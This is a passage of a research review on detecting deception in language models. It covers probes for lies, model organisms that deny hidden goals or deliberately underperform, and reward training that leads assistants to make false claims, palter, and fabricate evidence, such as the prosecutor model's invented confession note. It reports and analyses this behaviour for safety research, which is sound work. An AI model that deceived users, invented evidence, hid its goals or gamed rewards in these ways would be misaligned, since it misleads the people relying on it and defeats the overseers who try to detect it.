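| Gemma-3-27B | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

The knowledge direction clearly outperforms the random directions in Llama and Mistral, but only slightly in Qwen. It does not outperform them in Gemma, though that test had only 34 lies. A persona direction also outperforms the random ones in Mistral, so wording does not explain everything that persona directions detect.

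Even the good results are hard to interpret. A simple text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question. An ordinary instruction probe at the same layer did about as well in Llama (0.779). When Al Zami and colleagues applied the direction to Gemma's instructed lies, which are mostly not about what Gemma knows, the result reversed (0.277).

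That last failure is relevant to the page about sound. A knowledge direction can expose "I do not know" as a lie because that sentence is false if the model knows the answer. But it can't expose "sound travels through empty space" this way, because the model knows whether sound crosses a vacuum whichever side it argues, so the reading could be equally high on an honest page and a false one. At most, the reading would help rule out ignorance as the reason for the false claim.

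### How few lies a strict cut-off catches

Most of these results are rankings, but Al Zami and colleagues also tested detectors at a fixed cut-off, set for each dataset so that it flagged 1% of the honest answers. In Llama, the enlarged persona direction caught 47% of the lies, the instruction probe 32% and the knowledge direction 21%. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught half of the lies in any of the four models.

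The cut-off also has to come from the right kind of text. The same instruction probe ranked the lies about hazardous knowledge well (AUROC 0.936), but it caught none of the 139 lies when the cut-off was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. Errors in setting cut-offs have also affected published results. In a well-known 2025 result, a probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code behind that result, and the figure fell to 73.2% after they corrected it.

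Suppose one response in a hundred is a lie, and a detector catches 47% of lies while flagging 1% of honest responses. In 10,000 responses it would flag 47 lies and 99 honest responses, so about two thirds of the responses it flagged would be honest.

### Detectors that seem to reach belief

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on some of the model organisms on which Cooney and colleagues' detectors had failed. They trained probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts in which most of the lies contradict something stated earlier in the conversation. Their larger probes also took several layers and many tokens as input at once. To score a denial, they asked a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in "Yes" and "No" in turn, and took the difference between the probe's two scores.

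In one comparison, two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has it, so only its denial is a lie. With the written reasoning removed, a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and caught 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 3%. Neither the wording of the denials nor an instruction in the prompt can explain this separation.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probe within each of eight model organisms, comparing denials of the organism's real goal with denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for the last, which deliberately does badly at mathematics. That last score rose to 0.93 when an example of the behaviour appeared in the conversation, which fits their suspicion that the model did not otherwise believe it had the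 goal. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could spot in the model's reasoning and honest denials that the monitor did not flag.

One model organism provides some evidence that the probe tracks belief and not just a topic the model was trained on. It steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, denies doing so, and behaves normally with free-tier customers. The probe separated its enterprise denials from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. On the free tier, where the model's weights and training history are identical, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona might be said to believe it has no such goal. If so, the probe tracks what the model believes in its current role, and it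 might not flag a model playing a committed advocate for the claim that sound travels in space.

The result on politically sensitive topics is less informative about belief. Models developed in China answered 90 questions that such models are known to answer falsely. A model from Anthropic judged the answers, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the clearly truthful and clearly deceptive ones. On all but the smallest model, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98. This shows that detection works on lies that no researcher trained into the model. But truthful and deceptive answers to such questions are worded differently, and a probe could be detecting official phrasing.

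Hollinsworth and colleagues' test with hints controls for the prompt better, because they resampled the same hinted question until they had one response that followed the hint and one that kept the model's original answer. Their best probes scored close to the maximum on all but the smallest models. However, the hint was an answer key, and the follow-up question was whether the model would have given the same answer without it. The probe may have detected that the model used the key, and a model can use the key while representing its answer as true.

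Asking the organisms whether they had lied worked about as well as probing them. When Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, the median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, against 0.908 for their most flexible probe. In a 2026 lie-detection competition, the winner among methods with access to activations also relied on the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. Al Zami and colleagues' detector would have come 16th of 30. The agreement between probes and self-reports makes it more likely that both reflect information the model has about its own honesty. It also means both could fail together if a role changes what the model would admit.

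### A high score on a persuasive page

All of these tests use short responses, usually with one true or false claim. A persuasive page mixes false claims with true ones, and much of its effect can come from what it stresses. The standard instruction probe averages its scores over the whole response, so a few false sentences can have little effect on the result. Suppose a page has 20 sentences, two of them false. A detector that responded only to falsity might give 0.9 to the false sentences and 0.1 to the rest, for an average of 0.18. A detector that responded to the instruction to persuade might give every sentence 0.6. The second detector would score the page higher, even though its scores don't distinguish the false sentences from the true ones.

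A high average on the page about sound would therefore show only that the model wrote it in a state resembling the one in the detector's training examples. To conclude more, a researcher would need to score individual claims and have the same model argue the true side under the same instructions. Some sentences could appear word for word on both pages, such as "The evidence supports this conclusion", which would be false on one page and true on the other. If a detector separated the false uses from the true ones in many debates, with a cut-off chosen on honest persuasive pages, then a high score on "sound travels through empty space" would be decent evidence of a knowing falsehood.

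That evidence would cover only the one sentence. It is true that "sounds" of planets have been published, and Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly do not aim to detect misleading truths. Luikham's results suggest that detectors can sometimes catch omissions, since one trained on unordered deception recognized 77.1% of omissions in new examples of the same kind. But those models were withholding a specific fact that the prompt had given them. Honest advocates also choose which of many true facts to dwell on, and none of these studies tested whether a detector can distinguish honest selection from deceptive selection.

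A low score would be even weaker evidence. The page does what the user asked, and most of the earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested ranked false statements that followed instructions above true statements that went against them.

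## Whether the representation of truth affects the argument

Suppose a well-tested probe marks "sound travels through empty space" as false while the model argues for it. The model might have written the same argument without representing the claim as false. In that case, researchers could detect the truth signal, but it would have no effect on the argument.

A model can represent whether a claim is true without that representation affecting its argument, because it computes more than it ends up using. A user might follow a claim with a request to correct it, translate it or count its words, so it can be useful for the model to work out early that the claim is false, even if it never uses the result. A probe can also detect a pattern that the model doesn't use. The probe is trained to find any combination of thousands of activation values that predicts the label, and the model's later layers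 may not respond to that combination.

Researchers can show that a model uses the signal by changing it and seeing whether the argument changes, or by checking whether arguments differ systematically depending on whether the model represents the claim as true. Changing the signal requires controls, because any large enough change can disturb an answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to reduce false statements without retraining, recommends comparing each change with one of the same size in a random direction. It also recommends repeating the test on paraphrases and on matched statements with the labels reversed.

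*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes what looks like a truth signal that Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, does not use. At its best layer, about a third of the way through the model, a linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. But removing the direction the probe had found changed the output in only three cases, about as many as an unrelated control did. The probe was only about 61% accurate in the later layers where the study took its main measurements, so the small effect may just mean that the probe found a poor direction. A more accurate probe would not by itself show whether the model uses the signal. Jayabahu's probe was perfectly accurate, but Jayabahu does not claim that the model used the information it detected.

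### Changing the signal inside the model

Tests on simple inferences give better evidence that a model uses its representation of truth. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether making a model represent a premise as less true affects how it represents a conclusion that depends on it. One of their questions is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt labels two premises correct: New York is in the northern hemisphere, and December is during the winter there. The last line labels one of the two answers correct.

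In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues pushed the activations at the end of each premise towards "false" in layers 8 to 14, then used a probe along the same direction to read whether the model represented the conclusion as true. The probability that the conclusion was true fell by up to about ten percentage points when it followed from the premises, and rose when it contradicted them. If the push had merely carried over into the next sentence, both probabilities would have fallen, so the model seems to use its representation of whether one claim is true to work out whether another is. Because the conclusion was measured only with a probe, the result doesn't show whether this affects what the model writes.

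The probes also reacted to context they should have ignored. Those trained on questions without premises often responded about as strongly to scrambled or unrelated premises as to the real ones. A version of OLMo trained to follow instructions also appeared more likely than the base version to treat earlier sentences as true, even when they conflicted with its own evaluation. If this carries over to longer text, a model writing about sound in space might treat the false claims in its first paragraph as established by the third.

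Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements incorrectly, then removed a truth direction from its activations at layer 20. The direction separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98), but removing it changed only 18.1% of the model's answers. The model evidently used this information to some extent, but most of its answers did not depend on it.

They also used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, and removed 16 at a time. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them.

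| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest probe weight | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Chosen by probe weight and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features with the highest probe weights affected the probe about three times as much as the features high on both rankings did, but changed only half as many answers. A probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses. They became a much better guide when Tiwari and colleagues also took into account how active each feature was.

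Removing these features did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing the set that was high on both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Some imbalance was to be expected, because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements. The fall in accuracy from 40% to 33% is more informative, because accuracy should have moved closer to 50% if the model had been using the truth signal to find the wrong answer. The features seem instead to use the truth signal to push the model towards saying "True", and there is little sign that the model used the signal to lie.

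In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, directions specific to one type of truth were much better than general ones at steering Llama-8B's answers to 1,024 factual questions. The direction that works best for monitoring many kinds of statement may therefore be a poor choice for testing whether a model uses its representation of truth.

All these experiments end in a short answer or a probe reading, and none involves persuasion. When a user asks for a page arguing that sound crosses a vacuum, the request fixes the conclusion. The truth signal could still influence which evidence the model invents, or whether it leaves out the fact that sound needs something to travel through. Counting reversed answers would miss these effects. Researchers would also have to calibrate their pushes on persuasive text, because the push that Lampinen and colleagues tested had opposite effects before and after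 the conversation about chakras.

### Arguing people into and out of conspiracy theories

Experiments on real persuasion measure what models write and how readers respond, but not the models' activations. Costello and colleagues ran four such experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people with ratings between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each one to a model that argued for or against the theory. People typically sent four or five messages. In all but the third experiment, the prompts for both sides allowed the model to invent evidence.

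The table shows the first three experiments, all with GPT-4o. A claim counts as clearly false if an automated fact-checker scored it below 40 out of 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | Clearly false claims, for | Clearly false claims, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
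| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The near-equal effects in the first two rows are what make the model look indifferent to the truth. But the averages conceal a difference. In the first experiment, 16% of the people whom the model argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. (People still rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 against 3.84.)

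In the fourth experiment, models differed in whether they were more persuasive when arguing for or against the theories. Claude Opus 4.6 moved people further when it argued for them (23.2 points versus 17.1), while Gemini 3 Pro moved people further when it argued against them (25.3 versus 16.1). Grok 4 was roughly as persuasive in both directions. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points when instructed to raise it, mainly because it argued against the theory in 62.5% of those conversations.

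The choice of participants could explain much of the equality. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, the truth had an advantage mainly with confident listeners, whereas Costello and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were unsure. They may not have known enough to catch a false claim. If so, the equal effects are due more to the listeners' lack of knowledge than to the model.

The shares of false claims are more suggestive. The ordinary GPT-4o was equally free to invent evidence on both sides, but made clearly false claims about five times as often when it argued for the theories. Still, a model could produce this difference without knowing which claims are false. Texts that promote conspiracy theories contain more false claims than texts that debunk them, and the model could be imitating each kind.

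Imitation is a less convincing explanation of what happened when the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. The model did not argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these and found that the model often began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, so the demand for accuracy could change which side it took. The conversations in which it did not argue for the theory lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model raised belief by about 64% as much as the ordinary version did. Overall, the average increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for about 4 points of that fall, and the conversations in which the model failed to argue its side account for about 3. The instruction barely affected the model's success in arguing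 against the theories.

The remaining effect looks like paltering. The model could stress suggestive facts, leave out their context, or place true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. Outright falsehoods may not have mattered much even when the model was free to use them. In the most accurate quarter of the ordinary GPT-4o's conversations, belief in the theories still rose by 11.5 points, almost the same as the overall average. However, the experiment did not randomize accuracy, and some theories have more true facts to draw on than others.

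### Debating for and against a stated view

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, began by asking the models what they believed, which Costello and colleagues did not do. They put 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One dilemma is whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each question several times, then reworded it, and dropped it if any of the models gave a different answer to the new wording. This left 145 questions. The models then debated one another in pairs, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

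Carro and colleagues summarized the results as Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. The probability that a debater with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ is

1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own view. In debates where the two sides took turns, o3 had an overall rating of 107.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 6.0, which corresponds to o3 winning about 64% of the time. But when each argued for its own view, their ratings were almost the same. When models faced questions from the judge instead of an opponent, they also won more often arguing for their own view.

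Yet the arguments against a model's own view seemed better written. GPT-5-chat compared each model's arguments for opposite sides of the same question, without being told which side the model favoured. It more often chose the argument against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported (p < 0.0001 for each). It also judged these arguments slightly more aggressive, choosing them as the less attacking of the pair only 46.4% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that models may elaborate more when they argue for what they don't believe, as human liars sometimes do, but are unsure how far the comparison holds.

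The judge's own opinions offer a simpler explanation for the wins. In debates where both sides argued simultaneously, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its usual answer to a question 84.5% of the time on average, across all the models and sides it heard. Suppose a debater agrees with that usual answer on 90% of the questions. Even if belief had no effect on its arguments, it would win

0.9 × 0.845 + 0.1 × 0.155 ≈ 78%

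of its debates when it argued for its own view, and 22% when it argued against it. Carro and colleagues had every model argue both sides, which makes the comparison between models fair. It doesn't solve this problem, because the side a model believes may usually be the side the judge favours. A biased judge would also explain how the better-written arguments could lose.

The debates are also limited by their subjective dilemmas, which have no agreed answer. They can show whether a model's stated view affects its argument, but not whether truth does. Even a view that stays the same when the question is reworded may be little more than a habit of answering learned from approval training.

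When the models could choose a side, they tended to stick to these stated views. They rarely switched when the prompt gave no information about the judge, but when it described a judge who was likely to disagree with them, they often switched to win the judge over.

### What equal success leaves open

A model that persuades readers equally well of true and false claims could be ignoring the truth, or it could be using its knowledge of the truth to make up for a weak case. Suppose the available evidence alone would move readers 10 points towards a true claim and 4 points towards a false one. A model that adds 2 points through rhetoric to either claim would move readers 12 and 6 points. A model that works harder on the false claim might add 8 points to that one and 2 to the true one, moving readers 12 points towards each.

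If true claims are easier to defend, equal success in arguing for true and false claims is evidence that the model treats the two differently. If they are no easier to defend, as may be the case when listeners are unsure, equal success is weak evidence either way.

The conspiracy experiments partly fit the idea of compensation. Even when GPT-4o stuck to its side, requiring it to be accurate reduced its persuasive effect by about a third when it argued for the theories, and by little or nothing when it argued against them. Invented evidence had apparently been making up for a weaker case. But a model can invent evidence without representing it as false. It might make up a study whenever it has no real one to cite, including when it defends a true but obscure claim.

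The arguments in Jones and colleagues' experiments have the same ambiguity. When models defended wrong answers, they used less mathematics, appealed less often to general principles, and more often acknowledged the listener's point before disagreeing. They may have avoided proofs because a proof would expose the error, or they may have had no proof to offer.

Averages can also hide a large difference. Jones and colleagues' human persuaders did about equally well for and against their own answers, but their success rates diverge when true and false assigned answers are counted separately:

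| Persuader's original answer | Success arguing for the true answer | Success arguing for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 56% | 26% |
| Wrong | 74% | 43% |

People who had answered the question incorrectly were more persuasive whichever side they argued. Their beliefs might have caused this, but so might the questions, since listeners may be easier to persuade on questions that persuaders get wrong. Researchers would have to assign beliefs at random to separate these two explanations.

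In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), researchers assigned beliefs to models by writing in the prompt what each one believed and how strongly. Models were more persuasive when they argued for their assigned belief, especially if it was strong. When they had to argue against it, a stronger belief made every model except Microsoft's Phi-4 less persuasive. However, a model told that it strongly rejects a claim may argue for it less persuasively because that fits the role described in the prompt.

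### Assigning the belief before the side

A better experiment would instil the belief through training and leave it out of the prompt. Researchers could make up a metal alloy and train one copy of a model on plain statements that sound travels faster in it than in steel, and another copy on statements that sound travels more slowly in it. The training text should contain no arguments, so that neither copy learns better material for arguing. It should also not teach the copies to recognise fabrications, since that might change how they use what they know. Researchers would then ask neutral questions to check that each copy had acquired its belief.

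Next, each copy would write pages for both sides, using the same file of evidence, for readers who know nothing about the alloy. The evidence should be balanced, and the researchers should repeat the neutral questions after each copy has read it, to check whether the evidence has changed its answers. Because the researchers wrote the file, they could see exactly what each page left out or made up, which would help them detect paltering as well as lies.

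Suppose they count the invented measurements on each page:

| | Argues "faster" | Argues "slower" |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that believes "faster" | 2 | 6 |
| Copy that believes "slower" | 6 | 2 |

The effect of belief is the difference between the two sides in the first row minus the same difference in the second: (2 − 6) − (6 − 2) = −8. If "slower" were simply harder to defend, both copies might invent 2 measurements for "faster" and 6 for "slower", and the result would be (2 − 6) − (2 − 6) = 0. This calculation would also remove the effect of a reader who favours one answer, which Carro and colleagues' comparison could not do.

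The researchers would apply this calculation to both the content of the pages and the changes in readers' beliefs. If the copies ignored their own beliefs, both results would be close to zero. If they compensated, belief would affect the content but not how well the pages persuaded readers. If belief affected both, and each copy was less persuasive when it argued against its own view, the copies would be using their beliefs without fully compensating for them.

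This would show that the belief matters, but not that it acts through the signal a probe reads. To test that, the researchers could weaken the signal while each copy argues against its belief, and compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions. If the copy relies on the signal to compensate, its page should become less persuasive, perhaps because it now cites a measurement that refutes its claim. The page should become more persuasive if the signal had been weakening the argument. If persuasiveness didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, since the model might hold the same information in directions the researchers hadn't changed.

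## What training for approval or persuasion does to belief and to reporting

The alloy experiment would use training to change what a model believes. Training for approval or persuasion instead makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. It might leave the model's knowledge intact and change only what the model reports, or it might damage the knowledge too. A model that wrote the page about sound would be asserting something it takes to be false in the first case, but might just be mistaken in the second.

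### How a reward can pay for a false claim

Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant whether a cheap television has a feature that it lacks. The customer rates an honest "no" at 3 out of 5. A false "yes" gets a 5 if the customer believes it and a 1 if the customer catches it. If customers catch a fraction c of the false answers, the average rating for a false "yes" is

5(1 − c) + 1·c = 5 − 4c.

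This is higher than 3 whenever c is below 0.5. If customers catch four in five false answers, lying gets an average rating of 1.8, and honesty does better. If they catch only one in five, lying averages 4.2. The truth about the television affects the rating only through the customer's ability to check it.

During training, the model typically writes several answers, and the training algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If two false answers get rewards of 5 and two honest ones get rewards of 3, the average is 4, so the false answers become more likely. The algorithm does not specify how this happens inside the model. The model's representation of the television might change, or it might stay the same while the model says "yes" anyway.

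People are too slow to rate every answer, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. If the raters tend to miss a certain kind of error, the reward model will probably miss it too.

A reward for persuasion is the change in the listener's confidence in a conclusion, μ_T − μ₀, where μ₀ is the confidence before the conversation and μ_T is the confidence afterwards. A model can increase this reward by inventing evidence, even when the conclusion is true.

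### An early result and its flaws

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval training makes models better at misleading people. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program.

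After the training, people approved the models' work more often, although it was barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for the stories, with a reward model built for that task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for the programs. Models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for correctness misled people far less often.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong answers with a probe, but it did little better than guessing on the approval-trained models. Other researchers had reached an AUROC of 0.993 with a similar probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever its prompt contained a trigger. Wen and colleagues concluded that a probe that detects deliberately trained deception might not detect deception that training produces by accident. But a small model that writes a faulty program may not know that it is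 faulty, and then a probe has no hidden knowledge to find.

A later re-examination makes this explanation more likely for the stories. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

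They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, so higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. In the original study, the models did mislead evaluators more often, but they mostly could not have known the answers about the stories, so this was closer to bluffing than to lying.

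### A shopping assistant with the answer in its prompt

Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment avoids this problem by putting the relevant fact in the prompt. A customer asks for a particular feature and chooses between three products, but can see only their prices. The assistant also has a list of their features. Liang and colleagues varied the list's information about the requested feature for the cheapest product, and a second model classified what the assistant told the customer.

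They compared models before and after approval training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table gives the share of conversations in which Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Feature in the assistant's list | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Claims became more positive in every row, including the one where "yes" is correct. Results for the older Llama-2-7B were similar, with false claims about absent features rising from 18.8% to 70.9%.

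The last two rows involve different kinds of falsehood. A positive claim contradicts the assistant's information when the list marks the feature as absent, but is a bluff with no basis when the list omits the feature. Liang and colleagues conclude that training amplifies deception more when the truth is unknown, because the odds of a positive claim rose more in that case. But the rate of positive claims grew about fourfold for unstated features and almost sixfold for absent ones, so the conclusion depends on whether odds or rates are compared.

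The trained model's claims still depended partly on the facts. It told customers that the feature was missing in 25.8% of the conversations where the feature was absent and 1.2% of those where it was present. Cramér's V, which measures the association between the facts and the claims on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 before training to 0.269 after. About half of the association remained, although Liang and colleagues describe the model as largely indifferent to the truth.

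The researchers tested whether the model still knew the facts by asking it whether the product had the feature and recording the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". After training, the model claimed much more often that the product had the feature even when it gave "yes" a low probability. They conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, rather than confused about it.

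This is plausible, but answer probabilities are a fairly weak measure of belief. The question offered no "don't know" option, even though some of the lists omitted the feature. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that such probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. A low probability next to a positive claim shows that the two conflicted in that conversation, but establishing that the model's knowledge as a whole survived training would require comparing the accuracy of its answers before and after.

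The models were also small and date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models differ widely under similar commercial pressure. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checks with a neutral question that a customer-service model knows what a customer is owed, then gives it a private note urging it to save the company money. In most settings, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never made a false claim to these customers, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in more than half the conversations. The incentive came from a prompt rather than from training, but these differences suggest that the shopping results may not apply to every approval-trained model.

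Training also made the assistant palter, which means misleading customers without saying anything false. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant correctly named the two models that had one. Afterwards it recommended the third, whose filter type was not listed, as the "cheapest option that may meet your requirement", and did not mention that the other two had HEPA filters. Liang and colleagues found that paltering became much more common after training, and that its estimated harm to customers' choices nearly doubled, exceeding that of unverified claims.

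### What the Bullshit Index measures

Liang and colleagues turn their correlation between belief and claim, r, into a single number, the Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|.

The correlation can be calculated as

r = (mean p where y = 1 − mean p where y = 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q)),

where p is the probability the model gives to a statement, y is 1 if it claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements that it claims are true.

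Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, so σ is about 0.354. If it honestly claims that the first two are true and the others are false, the mean probability is 0.85 for the statements it calls true and 0.15 for those it calls false. Then r = 0.7/0.354 × 0.5 ≈ 0.99, and the index is about 0.01. The table compares this case with three other ways of making claims from the same beliefs.

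| Speaker | Claims about the four statements | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | true, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Consistent liar | false, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Assigned advocate | true, false, true, false | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Eager seller | true, true, true, false | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The liar has the same index as the honest speaker because the formula ignores the sign of r, so Liang and colleagues check the sign separately. The advocate scored 0.86 because its sides were assigned, so a high index is not evidence that a speaker doesn't know the truth.

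The eager seller claims a statement is true whenever it assigns the statement a probability above 0.15. Its claims depend entirely on its beliefs, but its index is 0.35, compared with 0.01 for the honest speaker. Approval training raised the index by 0.285 in the shopping experiment. A lower threshold for saying "yes" could explain some or all of that rise, even if the claims became no more random relative to the model's beliefs.

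The index also breaks down when beliefs barely vary. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, which looks like almost complete indifference. But this test used only scenarios in which the prompt described a drawback, such as a fund's high risk, and asked whether the model believed in the drawback and disclosed it. A model that reads its prompt should believe in nearly all of them, which leaves almost no variation in belief for its disclosures to follow. If a model was certain of every drawback and disclosed them all, the index would be undefined. (The published correlation for GPT-4o-mini, −0.48, also doesn't match its index, which would require a correlation of about 0.048 in size.)

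### Training a prosecutor

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models directly for changing a listener's belief. They built a courtroom game from records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model being trained plays the prosecutor and has a numbered list of the evidence. A second model plays the juror, who cannot see the list and reports a probability of guilt after each of three rounds. The reward is the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

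The prosecutor's instructions include "Be honest about what you present", but the reward does not depend on following them. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps. With a stubborn juror who starts at a 10% probability of guilt, the average rise in that probability went from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.9.

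Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. A fabrication here is a specific detail, such as a named witness or a document, that is not in the evidence. This strict definition makes the count more reliable than in an open-ended debate, where a judge would have to decide whether each claim is true. By the end of training, nearly every game with the stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of games for a model trained with a neutral juror who started at 50%.

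One trial shows how the reward leads to this. Two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and remarked that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In the next round, the trained prosecutor model supplied the kind of evidence the juror had said was missing. It produced a handwritten note from one of the men that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described surveillance video from a pub, although the trials in the collection end in 1913.

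The design of the game made this unusually easy, because the juror is told that whatever evidence the prosecutor reveals is always true. In terms of the shopping example, c is close to zero. The experiment therefore shows what the reward produces when the listener has been told to trust the evidence and cannot check it. Real listeners might notice that a Victorian pub could not have had a surveillance video, and Wei and colleagues accept that simulated jurors may not respond as people do.

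Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games from the test cases, adjusting for the prompt, the model and the difficulty of the case. Fabrication, misrepresenting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe were all associated with a higher final probability of guilt, but so were logical appeals. The reward didn't specifically favour false arguments, but it didn't discourage them either.

After the training, the models also fabricated substantially more outside the courtroom, when they played a seller persuading someone to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient. The larger model's number of fabrications more than doubled.

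### Asking the prosecutor about its own fabrications

A fabrication could be a lie or a hallucination, depending on whether the model recognizes that the claim has no support. To find out which, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from copies of each model saved at the start, middle and end of training. They had each copy judge the claims from all three stages, which separates changes in the claims from changes in the model judging them.

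The model is asked about the claim in two ways. For the direct question, it sees the case and the evidence, outside any argument, and is asked whether the claim is a true and accurate fact about the case. For the in-role question, the trial is replayed up to just before the model made the claim. The judge then interrupts and asks the same thing, adding that the model must answer truthfully for the court record.

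Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize as false, probably because they were more blatant. But given the same claims, later copies of the model accepted more of them as true. The models also made more mistakes when playing their role than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are deliberate, while others arise because the model no longer recognizes that it made up the claim.

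The in-role mistakes are hard to interpret. A prosecutor who admits mid-trial that a claim is unsupported damages its own case, so when the model calls a fabricated claim true, it could be lying again rather than failing to recognize the fabrication. The direct question doesn't create this pressure, so the decline there is better evidence that the model got worse at recognizing fabrications.

Even that evidence is incomplete, because the test contained only fabricated claims. A model that had become more inclined to answer "true" to everything would appear to have become worse at recognizing fabrications. Hundreds of rewarded games in which it confidently asserted facts about trials could easily produce this habit. Adding real items from the evidence to the test would reveal the habit, because the model would call those true more often too.

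The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. In one forgery case, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote that it needed irrefutable evidence to remove the juror's remaining doubt. It then listed a handwriting expert, bank records and a witness, none of which existed, as items 12, 13 and 14, and did not describe them as invented. It seems to have worked out what evidence would help and then treated that evidence as available, which doesn't fit either an honest mistake or a deliberate lie very well.

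### Better recognition without more honesty

If the models fabricated because they could not recognize fabrications, teaching them to recognize fabrications should help. Wei and colleagues added this task to the persuasion training. When the model was asked the in-role question, it had to classify real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one detail changed, and fabricated claims. They included the paraphrases and altered copies to keep the model from relying on length or style.

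The models learned to identify fabrications almost perfectly, but they used almost as many kinds of misaligned strategy per game as models that had not been taught to do this. Wei and colleagues count 11 such strategies, including fabrication, misrepresentation and threats. Recognizing fabrications evidently did not stop the models from using the strategies that the reward favoured.

This measure counts how many kinds of strategy appear in a game, so a game with one fabrication scores the same as a game with six. The lesson could therefore have reduced the number of fabrications without changing the score. The models may also have learned to answer the judge's question correctly without making the same check when they wrote their arguments.

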